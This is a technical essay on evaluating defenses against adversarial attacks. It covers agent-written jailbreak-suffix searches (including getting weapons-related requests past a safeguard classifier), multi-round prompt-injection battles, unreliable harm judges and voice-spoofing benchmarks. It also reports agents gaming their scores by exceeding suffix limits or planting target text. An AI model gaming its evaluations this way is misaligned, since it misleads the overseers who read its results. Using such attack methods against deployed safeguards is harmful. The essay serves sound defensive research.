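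On ten of 24 defended models, this search found 3.0 to 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. Yao and colleagues claimed to automate only the tedious trial and error. People still had to invent any technique that the library lacked, and Yao and colleagues did not think a fully automated method could produce truly new attacks.

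### Attacking published defenses from their code

Language models can also read a defense's code and write programs, so they might take over more of the expert's work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) tests agents on 75 defended image classifiers. The researchers took 51 from real research code, after filtering more than 600,000 papers and discarding the many defenses they could not run. The other 24 come from a self-study course that reimplements published defenses as simply as possible. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return copies altered by no more than a set limit. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on these copies is less than half its accuracy on the original images.

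When Carlini and colleagues asked models to write a complete attack in one go, none broke a defense. The researchers then built an agent that follows the four steps a human attacker would take. The table shows how far the agent got on the 51 real defenses when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

| Step | What the agent has to produce | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Code that takes an image and returns class probabilities | 31 |
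| Gradients | A version of that code that attackers can differentiate | 22 |
| One-step attack | A single move along the gradient, to check that the direction is useful | 13 |
| Full attack | Many such moves, as in PGD | 11 |

The exercises were much easier. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 (75 percent), but the paper gives two counts for real code: 9 of 51 in the caption of the main chart, and 6 of 51 in the text and the step-by-step breakdown. The results for individual defenses fit the lower count better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51, which is the 21 percent that later work cites, but only 13 of the exercises. *Claudini* cites 21 percent for real defenses and 75 percent for exercises, but these figures come from different models. Differences of about five defenses between the two models could be luck, but both did far worse on real code.

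Much of this gap comes from software problems. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures, 20 came at the first step, before the agent had a working model to attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the outdated first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. If all 16 belong to the real-code set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the remaining 35, or 31 percent.

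The later failures are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. The agent often couldn't find a differentiable substitute for part of a defense, and in one case it made up a gradient that just summed the pixels. When a defense had gradients but following them didn't produce a working attack, the agent never found the right fix. Even giving models the published paper that had broken a defense did not help much.

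A success in this benchmark isn't always a definitive break, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings. The scores are also old, and nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models. Agents now write and run attack code for many rounds without help, so they could probably score well above 21 percent today.

### An agent that rewrites the search algorithm

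*Claudini*, from March 2026, gave agents a narrower job. Instead of analyzing a defense, they had to improve the algorithm that searches for an attack suffix, starting from GCG and its descendants. Let $M$ be such an algorithm, $M(t)$ the suffix it finds for a target text $t$, and $L$ the loss that GCG minimizes. The agent tries to solve

$$\min_M \; \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^n L\big(M(t_j),\, t_j\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{cost}(M) \le B,$$

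where the cost is the number of arithmetic operations that the model performs during one attack. In each round, the agent reads the earlier methods and their scores, writes a new version, runs it and studies the result. It begins with a library of 33 published methods. The researchers keep back other targets that the agent never sees and use them for the final scores.

In one experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much computation per attack. The best algorithms from two separate agent runs got 75 and 80 percent of these requests past the model, compared with 48 percent for the best earlier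 method.

These figures somewhat overstate the agent's performance, because the researchers chose the version from each run that did best on the same 40 requests. They also chose the best of 33 earlier methods, so luck raised both results. A more serious problem is that the paper's appendix gives the first run's algorithm a success rate of 40 percent, which would put it behind the best earlier method. The second run is more convincing because the loss on the 40 requests also fell, from 0.91 to 0.23.

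In the other main experiment, the agent practiced on three unrelated models, trying to make each one print ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the agent could improve its score only by optimizing better or by finding a loophole. The resulting algorithms made Meta-SecAlign-70B print a fixed word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method had a success rate of 82 percent after tuning. The new attack is very strong, but it counts as generic because neither the agent nor the researchers adapted it to Meta SecAlign.

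Printing one word is also a much easier goal than making an agent send a file. The search worked directly on token IDs, and some of the suffixes may split into different tokens when written out as text. An attacker who can only submit text might therefore succeed less often.

### How much the agent added to ordinary tuning

Every attack algorithm has settings, such as its step size, that a standard program can tune automatically. *Claudini* used one such program, Optuna, to tune 25 of the earlier methods, with 100 trials for each. The agent ran only 100 experiments. By the sixth, it had beaten the best of Optuna's 2,500 trials, and its loss on the practice targets for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, eventually fell to about a tenth of Optuna's best.

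The advantage was much smaller on new targets. Averaged over five models, the agent's best algorithms had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. On Llama-2-7B they did no better than plain GCG, although the agent had practiced on that model. The comparison also slightly favors the agent, because Optuna tuned its methods on Qwen alone while the agent worked on three models. An agent seems to do better than ordinary tuning, but by less than the tenfold figure suggests.

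Most of the improvement came from recombining known methods. One of the agent's most successful combinations joined a method that optimizes weighted mixtures of tokens, gradually narrowing them to single tokens, with a gradient-scaling technique from another paper. An agent running on a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. Much of the remaining work was adjusting settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to restart stalled progress, such as replacing some tokens at random.

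The 2020 claim therefore looks too strong for the search itself, which agents can now improve with little help. But *Claudini* fixed the objective in advance, and Tramèr and colleagues consider defining a suitable objective the key part of any adaptive attack. To attack a model protected by a separate detector, someone would still have to work out what the detector measures and write a loss that includes it. *AutoAdvExBench* comes closer to testing that ability, and agents in early 2025 were poor at it.

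### Should defense papers have to survive such a search?

*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should at least withstand an attack search run by an agent, and that its robustness claims are not credible otherwise. This is a reasonable way to reject defenses, because a successful search refutes a robustness claim no matter who or what wrote the attack. A failed search is much weaker evidence that a defense is robust, and the paper describes its system as a lower bound on what agents can do.

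Many university groups could afford to have AI agents write attacks, at least against small models. The researchers used subscriptions costing $20 to $200 and ran each search on five graphics processors. With GPT-5.5, an experiment took about 19 minutes on average, so 100 would take around 32 hours. Tests on a 70-billion-parameter model need more expensive hardware.

White-box access is a bigger restriction. Developers defending an open model have the gradients they need, but those defending a proprietary model often don't. They can instead use a search that needs only the system's responses. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a language model reads a ranked list of past injections, guesses what kind of defense is active and suggests strategies. A second prompt then turns one strategy into a new injection. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) used this system to test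 its own detector, with Gemini 3.1 Pro rewriting each injection over six rounds. Unless each round tries many wordings, this is far fewer attempts than the 800 queries per scenario that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

The result of the search also depends on which methods the agent starts with. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on the practice targets when it started with all 33 methods, but 2.12 when it had only GCG and internet access, which is worse than Optuna's best result. An agent attacking a language model can draw on a long literature. One attacking a new kind of watermark would have much less to draw on, so its failure would be weaker evidence that the watermark is secure. The choice of model also matters, since an agent running on GLM-5.1 did worse than the best tuned method. A referee should therefore ask which model ran the search, what it started with and how many rounds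 it had.

Agents also game the score. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude found no real improvements after about 95 versions. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and started each attack from the previous best suffix. The practice loss fell sharply, but results on the held-out requests did not improve. Claude wasted about half of that run's 189 versions this way, so a defender who counted them all as serious attempts would overstate how hard the agent had tried.

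Testing on held-out targets does not catch every shortcut, so someone also has to read the algorithm the agent wrote. GPT-5.5 wrote a version that put the target text into the starting suffix, which the rules allowed. This version had the lowest held-out loss of any, 0.04, because the shortcut worked just as well on new random targets. The algorithm proved worse than ordinary tuned methods only when it was tested on a different task, attacking Meta SecAlign.

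Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tried something close to the proposed test on their own defense, which adds small learned gates to a language model to limit how much each part of the model attends to untrusted text. They had GPT-5.6-Sol rewrite the best *Claudini* attack for 50 rounds against the defended GPT-OSS-20B, using six practice cases. On two sets of 100 new cases, the chosen version still succeeded more than half the time, but it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or one trained with SecAlign's method.

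This defense would fail under a strict pass-or-fail rule. The extra computation the attack needed is more informative, although a longer search or a new team could change that figure. Five of the nine authors also worked on *Claudini*, so they know the attack well, but they are testing their own product. The factor of three may also understate the defense's benefit, since the agent tailored its attack to the new defense but not to the two comparison models.

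In the same paper, Shilov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train attackers that had no access to gradients. The attacker trained against their defense succeeded against it 3 percent of the time, while one trained against the SecAlign version succeeded against their defense 10 percent of the time. They think the first attacker was rewarded too rarely to learn much. An evaluator who searches for attacks only against the strongest version of a defense may therefore overestimate its robustness.

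If journals and conferences adopted the proposal, defenders would have a reason to tune their defenses to whichever search became standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to its fixed settings, but fixed settings also make an attack easier to prepare for. Some research on graph neural networks, which process data about linked items, fixes the attacked inputs too. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks on representative defenses and collected the attacked graphs for testing other defenses. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes this collection of about 2,700 graphs as a minimal standard for adaptive robustness, but the graphs are a static attack against any new defense because they were not adapted to it.

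Agents could avoid this if evaluators repeated the search for every defense. But downloading the algorithms that *Claudini* has already released and running them unchanged takes less work, and a rule that allowed this would soon produce another fixed standard attack like AutoAttack. The rule would have to require evaluators to run a new search against the finished defense and to give referees the agent's code and log.

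## Deciding whether a failed attack was strong enough

An attack may fail because the defense is good or because the attacker made a mistake, and the success rate is low either way. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected a set of checks that take little effort and help tell the two cases apart. They wrote the checks for image classifiers, but most also work for other systems.

### Five checks, in order

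The evaluator first runs the attack on the same model without the defense. If it fails there too, the code, the settings or the goal is probably wrong, and a failure against the defense is not evidence that the defense works. The static attacks on GPT-5 Mini described earlier, for example, failed both with and without a defense. The comparison model should stay close to the defended one. Developers often add parts unrelated to security, for example to recover lost accuracy, and Carlini and colleagues suggest removing only the protective parts. If the attack still fails, one of those other parts is interfering with it.

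*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a stricter version of this check. The evaluator builds a near-copy of the defense, plants an adversarial example in it, and runs the original attack. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against the real defense cannot support a claim that the defense has no adversarial examples. Finding the planted example is only a minimum requirement for the attack, because natural ones may be harder to find.

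The evaluator then gives the attack more steps and allows it to make larger changes to the input. Success should rise and eventually level off. If doubling the steps still raises the success rate, the search ended too early and the reported rate is too low. The attacks on RTV, JBShield's replacement, may have had this problem. If success falls when larger changes are allowed, the attack is faulty, because every smaller change is still allowed. With the usual limit on the size of changes to CIFAR-10 images, white-box attacks generally level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues mention a defense that took a million. Black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries.

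A curve can also level off because the search is stuck, so the next check removes the limit on the attacker's changes. The attack's success rate should then reach 100 percent. An attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any picture into the same gray square, and no classifier can do better than guess on gray squares. If a classifier seems to do better, the attack is faulty. Text has no exact equivalent, but a tester of the email assistant could write both the user's request and the incoming message. If the assistant still never sends the file, the test setup or the scoring is probably broken.

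White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. When they do worse, the usual cause is gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks input by input and studying the inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeded, since average success rates can hide them.

Finally, the attack should do better than random changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed, the attack can be improved. For a language model, a fair equivalent is an attacker who writes the same number of messages without seeing any replies.

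### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose an attack passes these checks and then fails 100 times against the defense. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of 100 failures is $(1-p)^{100}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of almost 3 percent per try. For other numbers of failures $n$, the upper bound is approximately $3/n$. Like the earlier bound for 200 static trials, this one covers only the attack that the evaluator ran.

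Even a small rate matters if the attacker can try again. With a 1 percent chance per try, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

After a hundred failures, the attack's success rate per try could still be as high as the upper bound of 2.95 percent, which would give it a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next hundred tries.

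Real tries are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. An average success rate of 1 percent may mean that attacks on one goal in 100 always succeed and attacks on the other 99 always fail. In that case, the share of goals achieved stays at 1 percent however many times the attacker tries. But an attacker who reads each reply and adjusts the next message may do far better than the formula predicts from the early failures.

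### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much difference the extra tries make. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, each with its own automatic test of success. In one, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context. In another, an assistant decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the rebuttal. The attacker is a language model that has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender starts each round with no memory of the others.

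The researchers ran 945 battles, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. They counted how many battles the attackers had won by various rounds.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3 of 945 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 35 of 945 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 48 of 945 |
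| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 85 of 945 |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 108 of 945 |

These figures come from the later version of the paper. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent after 15 rounds and the same 0 to 1 percent after one round.

A test that scored only the first message would have found almost nothing. Success was still rising at round 15, so the final figures are also too low by the convergence check above. The choice of attacker mattered too. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, while GPT-5.4 won only 17. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model's own refusals can limit what it finds.

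The last column shows that the rounds were not independent tries with a constant chance of success. Of the battles still undecided, attackers won about 0.3 percent in the first round, 1.7 percent per round in the next two, and 0.5 percent per round in the last five. The early rise suggests that the attackers learned from the first replies. The later fall is consistent with the easier scenarios dropping out first.

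A separate experiment directly tested whether attackers learn from earlier attempts. On three scenarios, with a limit of 15 attempts per battle, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those who could see neither won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against zero is still a large difference. The attackers without history failed in up to 540 attempts. Treating those attempts as independent gives an estimated success rate below about 0.6 percent per attempt, or 8 percent over 15 attempts, compared with the 36 percent of battles won by attackers with history.

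The defender's memory also affects the result. In another test, giving the defender a record of earlier rounds reduced the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. An evaluator has to decide whether the product's defender would have such a record. For example, an attacker who can open a new session for each attempt faces a defender without memory.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the messages from 62 successful battles. The messages worked again in 67 percent of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12 percent against the other two models. The failure of a saved attack on a new model is therefore weak evidence about that model. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario also had only five battles. If the attacker won none of the five, the upper limit on its win rate was still 43 percent by the method the researchers used.

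### When the scorer is wrong

A successful attack can look like a failure if the scorer misses it. When Jain and colleagues searched each full answer for forbidden content instead of applying their original rules, the number of attacker wins rose from 108 to 152. In a scenario about confidential vendor assessments, it rose from zero to 24 of 45. Some of the added cases are harmless, because the defender only repeated text the attacker had supplied. Others are real leaks that the original rules had excluded. One rule, meant to ignore text that looked like a refusal, mistook part of a protected email address for a refusal.

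Language models make less predictable scorers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with human votes on whether 596 answers were harmful. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. Recall divided by precision equals the judge's count of harmful answers divided by the human count. A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it counted about 17 percent more harmful answers than people did. Three general-purpose language models had recalls from 0.06 to 0.65, and the worst counted fewer than a tenth as many harmful answers as people did.

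These judges are also easy to mislead. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer reversed the general-purpose judges' verdicts in 39 to 88 percent of cases. A defense that trains a model to open every answer with an apology could therefore lower its measured attack success rate without withholding any harmful content.

A judge can make this kind of error and still agree with other judges on most answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small graders that can run on a personal computer agreed with the largest models on 67 to 83 percent of answers. But on one set of answers, they put the target's compliance rate at 1.0 percent, while the reference rate was 24.8 percent, because they had classified most of the compliant answers as evasive. When three quarters of the answers are not compliant, a grader can miss nearly all the successful attacks and still agree with a better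 judge most of the time.

A judge's false alarms can make a failed attack look successful, and they accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. Best-of-N is an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 independent answers, even if the model never complied.

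*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this using human labels on 6,642 answers. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. The paper also reports that judges were hardly better than chance. This probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which leaves out the obvious refusals. The result is still a good reason to be cautious about judges' verdicts on borderline answers.

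Evaluators can reduce both errors by reading a sample of the answers, including some that the judge marked as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

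### A privacy test with both faults

In a model-inversion attack, someone with white-box access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. The attacker adjusts the input to a separate face-generating model until the classifier recognizes the generated face as the chosen person. Another classifier, the evaluator, then checks whether the face resembles that person. A low recognition rate from the evaluator is supposed to mean that the defense protects privacy.

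Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, suspected that the standard attack was failing for technical reasons. Papers in this area usually run it with the same loss and step size for every defense, even when a defense changes the gradients the attack follows. Smith and colleagues tried two other losses, both with an initial step size ten times as large, and left the face generator and the defended models unchanged. One loss keeps a useful gradient even when the classifier gives one class a probability close to 1.

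On one set of faces, a stronger attack raised the recognition rate against a defense called NegLS from 10.5 to 69.2 percent. Against Trap-MID, the rate rose from 40.1 to 87.3 percent, higher than the 82.3 percent that the standard attack achieved with no defense. Across two sets of faces and 13 ways of training the classifier, leakage rose in 25 of 26 cases. The stronger attack also reached 96.9 percent on the undefended model, so the standard attack had been too weak even against a model with no defense.

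They then scored the same images with a new evaluator that had gone through adversarial training, which makes a classifier rely more on features that people can see. For one classifier that had itself gone through adversarial training, the recognition rate rose from 43.0 to 90.1 percent with the same attack. With the improved attacks, it reached 96.0 percent.

Changing only the evaluator or only the attack would not have been enough. The new evaluator gave NegLS an even lower leakage rate under the standard attack, 6.9 percent, so only a better attack could reveal that defense's weakness. For the adversarially trained classifier, changing the evaluator made a larger difference than changing the attack. The new evaluator recognized only 46.3 percent of the faces from the undefended model, so it doesn't simply produce higher leakage rates for every model. Smith and colleagues don't treat either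 evaluator as the truth. Having people compare the faces would be a useful next step.

### How large a budget is fair?

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker large computing resources and full knowledge of the defense because they want to know whether the defense works at all. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary. There is also a practical reason not to set a low limit on computation. Few real attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, so a limit between the two improves the defense's score without making anyone safer.

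One objection to this standard is that it may assume a stronger attacker than the product will face. A stranger who emails the assistant has no access to its parameters and may lose an account after a few suspicious messages. A company can reasonably want to know how its filter performs against that person, even if a laboratory with a computing cluster could break it. Carlini and colleagues allow for this view. They ask people who propose a defense for security to describe a realistic attacker, and they expect a test of one spam filter against outsiders to look very different from a test of a self-driving car's worst-case behavior.

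An unlimited attacker seems right for testing any general claim that a defense is robust. A limited attacker is acceptable for a claim about a particular product, if something outside the defense enforces the limit. A cap on messages per account is one such limit, but the test should then include an attacker with many accounts. The choice between them hardly matters for many published defenses, because Nasr and colleagues' successful searches typically needed only a few dozen queries.

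A defense that only makes attacks more expensive can still be useful, but its developers should state how much a successful attack costs. If each independent try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of one success is $c/p$. Suppose a try costs 2 cents and the defense reduces $p$ from 10 percent to 1 percent. A success then costs $2 instead of 20 cents. This would stop a spammer who earns 50 cents per victim, but not a thief who expects $500.

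Reusing a successful message lowers the attacker's cost per victim. A text that cost $2 to find and works on 1,000 people costs a fifth of a cent for each. A paper that claims its defense makes attacks more expensive should report success at several budgets, adapt the attack to the comparison models too, and test whether successful attacks can be reused. It should also date the estimate, because computation gets cheaper and attackers share their methods. Shilov and colleagues' estimate of the extra computation needed to break their defense is one such claim.

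### What proofs and secure designs leave to testing

A certificate of the kind described earlier makes this argument about budgets unnecessary within its scope, because no amount of computation will find an adversarial example that a correct proof rules out. Attacks can still check the proof, since one success inside the certified range means that the proof or the code has an error. A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover a rotated image. Carlini and colleagues add that most proof methods require a specially designed network, and that in 2019 verifying an ordinary network, even one of modest size, often took too much computation to be practical.

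Some agent defenses aim for a different kind of guarantee, based on the structure of the system. CaMeL, for example, plans the agent's actions in advance, so an injected instruction cannot add a new action as long as the software enforces the plan. To check whether an attacker could add one, an evaluator can carefully review the design and the code that enforces the plan instead of attempting thousands of injections.

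Other attacker goals still need testing. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a meeting time in Ben's email and send it to Anna. The plan fixes the action and the recipient, but whoever wrote the email can still supply a false time. The user may also approve a harmful exception, or the developer may have written an overly permissive rule. Testers should aim adaptive attacks at all three weaknesses.

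The wording of a guarantee deserves the same attention. A filter that blocks every answer containing a secret password guarantees only that this exact string won't appear. In one of Jain and colleagues' battles, the defender wrote out both the password and a version with its special characters replaced by codes, as in a web address. Such a filter would block the plain version but let the encoded one through if it appeared alone, and anyone could decode it.

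## How shared attack families raise a reported score

A defense trained on example attacks can score high because the test repeats the kinds of attack it was trained on, even when the test attacks are strong and the scoring is correct. Such a score is little evidence of how well the defense handles other kinds. In the email example, a company might train its filter on one public collection of injections and test it on another without noticing that both use the same few tricks.

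### Where one attack family ends

Attacks belong to one family if they work by the same mechanism, so a defense that stops one will probably stop the others. Two injections that present the malicious action as a step in the user's task belong to the same family even if they share no words. But people can describe a mechanism broadly or narrowly. One evaluator might group those two injections with every message that gives the assistant a reason to obey, while another might separate them because one imitates a form and the other imitates a colleague.

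The best-documented examples come from fake speech. A bank can check a caller's identity by voice, and an attacker can try to pass as a customer using text-to-speech or voice conversion, which makes one person's recording sound like someone else. Researchers compare detectors of such fakes in ASVspoof, a series of public challenges whose organizers supply the training and test recordings. Researchers usually report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects.

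Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASV spoof 2019*, used a speaker-recognition network to group that year's 19 attacks by how similar their recordings were. A10 and A11 were among the closest pairs. They use the same text-to-speech model and differ only in the last step, which produces the sound wave. Despite this similarity, both of the organizers' baseline detectors had error rates above 15 percent on A10 and at most 0.12 percent on A11.

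Attacks with different labels can also share a component that makes them similar to a detector. Paul, Sahidullah and Saha (2019), in *Generalization of Spoofing Countermeasures*, trained a detector on voice conversion alone, and it still had error rates below 0.4 percent on two text-to-speech attacks. Those two attacks generated sound with STRAIGHT, a program also used by two of the conversion attacks in the training data. Training on text-to-speech alone, however, raised the error rate on one of those conversion attacks from 1.5 to 19.5 percent. An evaluator therefore has to choose where to draw the boundary between attack families, state that choice, and check how much the result depends on it.

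### Five grades of overlap

Training and test sets can overlap in several ways, listed here from closest to loosest.

| What the two sets share | Example with the email filter |
|---|---|
| Duplicate inputs | The same message is in both sets |
| Same template | Two messages differ only in the file or address they name |
| Same generating tool | One attack program wrote both messages, for different goals |
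| Same mechanism | Different people wrote them, but both present the malicious action as part of the user's task |
| Same source dataset | The tricks differ, but the surrounding emails come from one collection |

The last grade can raise a score even when the attack is new, because the detector may have learned quirks of the collection. For example, all the speech in the 2019 challenge derives from one set of English sentences that volunteers read aloud in a sound-absorbing room.

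A claim of no overlap may rule out shared files but not shared attacks. *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a "no-overlap guarantee", meaning that no audio file is in both the training and evaluation sets. In the main experiments, however, the training data covers all 19 attacks from the 2019 challenge, and the evaluation uses six of them, so the main result measures detection of familiar attacks. The paper also describes a version trained on those six alone and tested on the other 13.

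### A pooled rate is a weighted sum

Suppose a test contains $k$ attack families. Family $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the test inputs, and the detector catches a share $r_i$ of that family. The pooled detection rate is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i r_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1.$$

In an invented test with ten equally weighted families, the developer used eight for training, and the detector catches 99 percent of those attacks. It catches 30 percent of attacks from the other two. The pooled rate is

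$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.852,$$

so the developer can truthfully report 85.2 percent. If the test had contained five familiar families and five new ones, the same detector would have scored

$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.645,$$

or 64.5 percent. With ten new families it would have scored 30 percent. The weights often reflect nothing more than which attacks were easy to collect.

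Once a detector is deployed, the attacker chooses the weights. An attacker who learns which family the detector misses most often can send only that family, and the detection rate then falls to the smallest $r_i$. In the example, 70 percent of the attacks would get through, rather than the 14.8 percent implied by the pooled rate. The rate on the weakest family therefore matters more to a defender than the average, and even that rate may be too optimistic, because the attacker may know a family that the test left out.

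However, the lowest of several measured detection rates is partly due to chance. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 90 percent for every family, and a tester tries 20 attacks from each of ten families. The chance that at least one family has a measured rate of 80 percent or lower is about 76 percent. A tester who finds a family with a low rate should try new attacks from it before concluding that the detector is worse at catching that family than the rest.

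### ASVspoof 2015, with five known attacks in ten

In the first ASVspoof challenge, participants received training examples of five attacks, S1 to S5. The test contained those five and another five, S6 to S10. *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) calls the first five known and the other five unknown. The organizers ranked the sixteen teams by their average error rate across the ten attacks, which gave known and unknown attacks equal weight. The last column below shows the average recalculated as if nine of the ten attacks had been known.

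| Team | Known attacks | Unknown attacks | Official average | Average with nine known in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408% | 2.013% | 1.211% | 0.57% |
| B | 0.008% | 3.922% | 1.965% | 0.40% |
| C | 0.058% | 4.998% | 2.528% | 0.55% |
| D | 0.003% | 5.231% | 2.617% | 0.53% |
| Mean of all 16 | 3.337% | 9.294% | 6.316% | 3.93% |

Team A won because it did best on unknown attacks. If nine in ten attacks had been known, it would have come fourth, so overlap can change a ranking as well as raise everyone's score. Wu and colleagues also note that the lowest error rate on unknown attacks was 671 times the lowest on known attacks, but the first rate is team A's and the second is team D's. Team A's error rate was about five times as high on unknown attacks as on known ones, while team D's was more than 1,700 times as high.

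The five "unknown" attacks were of two very different kinds. S6 to S9 produced their sound with STRAIGHT, as did four of the known attacks. S10 used MaryTTS, an open text-to-speech program that joins fragments of recorded speech. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions*, give results for a detector that combines six classifiers. On clean recordings, its error rate was 0.00 percent on the known attacks and on S6 to S9, but 28.87 percent on S10. The average is 2.9 percent over all ten attacks and 5.8 percent over the five unknown ones, so a bank that saw only these averages would not know how high the error rate on S10 was.

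Without a detector, S10 also raised the error rate of the organizers' speaker-verification system more than any other attack did, from 0.42 to 45.79 percent. Wu and colleagues expected fraudsters to concentrate on the most effective attacks, so they concluded that the error rates for those attacks are perhaps more representative than the average.

### ASVspoof 2019, with two known attacks in thirteen

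In 2019, the ASVspoof organizers greatly reduced the overlap between training and test attacks. The logical access part of the challenge, which covers synthetic and converted speech, had six training attacks (A01 to A06) and 13 test attacks (A07 to A19). Only two of the test attacks, A16 and A19, were known. They use the same algorithms as A04 and A06, respectively, but build their voices from other speakers' recordings.

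The next table gives the equal error rates of the two baseline detectors, B1 and B2, which use the same kind of classifier with different audio features. The second column lists the closest match to a training attack, based on Wang and colleagues' descriptions.

| Test attack | Closest match in the training set | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A07 | Same sound generator as A02, A03 and A05, plus a new filter | 0.00% | 12.86% |
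| A08 | Similar speech model to A01 | 0.04% | 0.37% |
| A09 | No close match | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| A10 | No close match | 15.16% | 18.97% |
| A11 | No close match | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| A12 | Same type of sound generator as A01 | 4.74% | 4.92% |
| A13 | No close match | 26.15% | 9.57% |
| A14 | No close match | 10.85% | 1.22% |
| A15 | Same type of sound generator as A01 | 1.26% | 2.22% |
| A16 | Same algorithm as A04 | 0.00% | 6.31% |
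| A17 | Same type of conversion model as A05 | 19.62% | 7.71% |
| A18 | Similar sound generator to A06 | 3.81% | 3.58% |
| A19 | Same algorithm as A06 | 0.04% | 13.94% |
| Pooled | | 9.57% | 8.09% |

Each pooled figure uses one threshold for all 13 attacks, as a working detector must, so it is not an average of the rows above it. For a single attack, the organizers can choose the threshold that suits that attack. B1's error rates on the individual attacks average 6.3 percent, well below its pooled rate of 9.57 percent.

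*ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) ranked the teams by pooled results and labeled each attack known or unknown. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later added a middle label, "varied", for attacks that share either the speech model or the sound generator with a training attack. For the five best entries, wholly unknown attacks were no harder to detect than known ones, and varied attacks were the hardest, mainly because of A17. A partly familiar attack can therefore be harder to detect than a new one, so an evaluator can't assume that every shared component raises the score.

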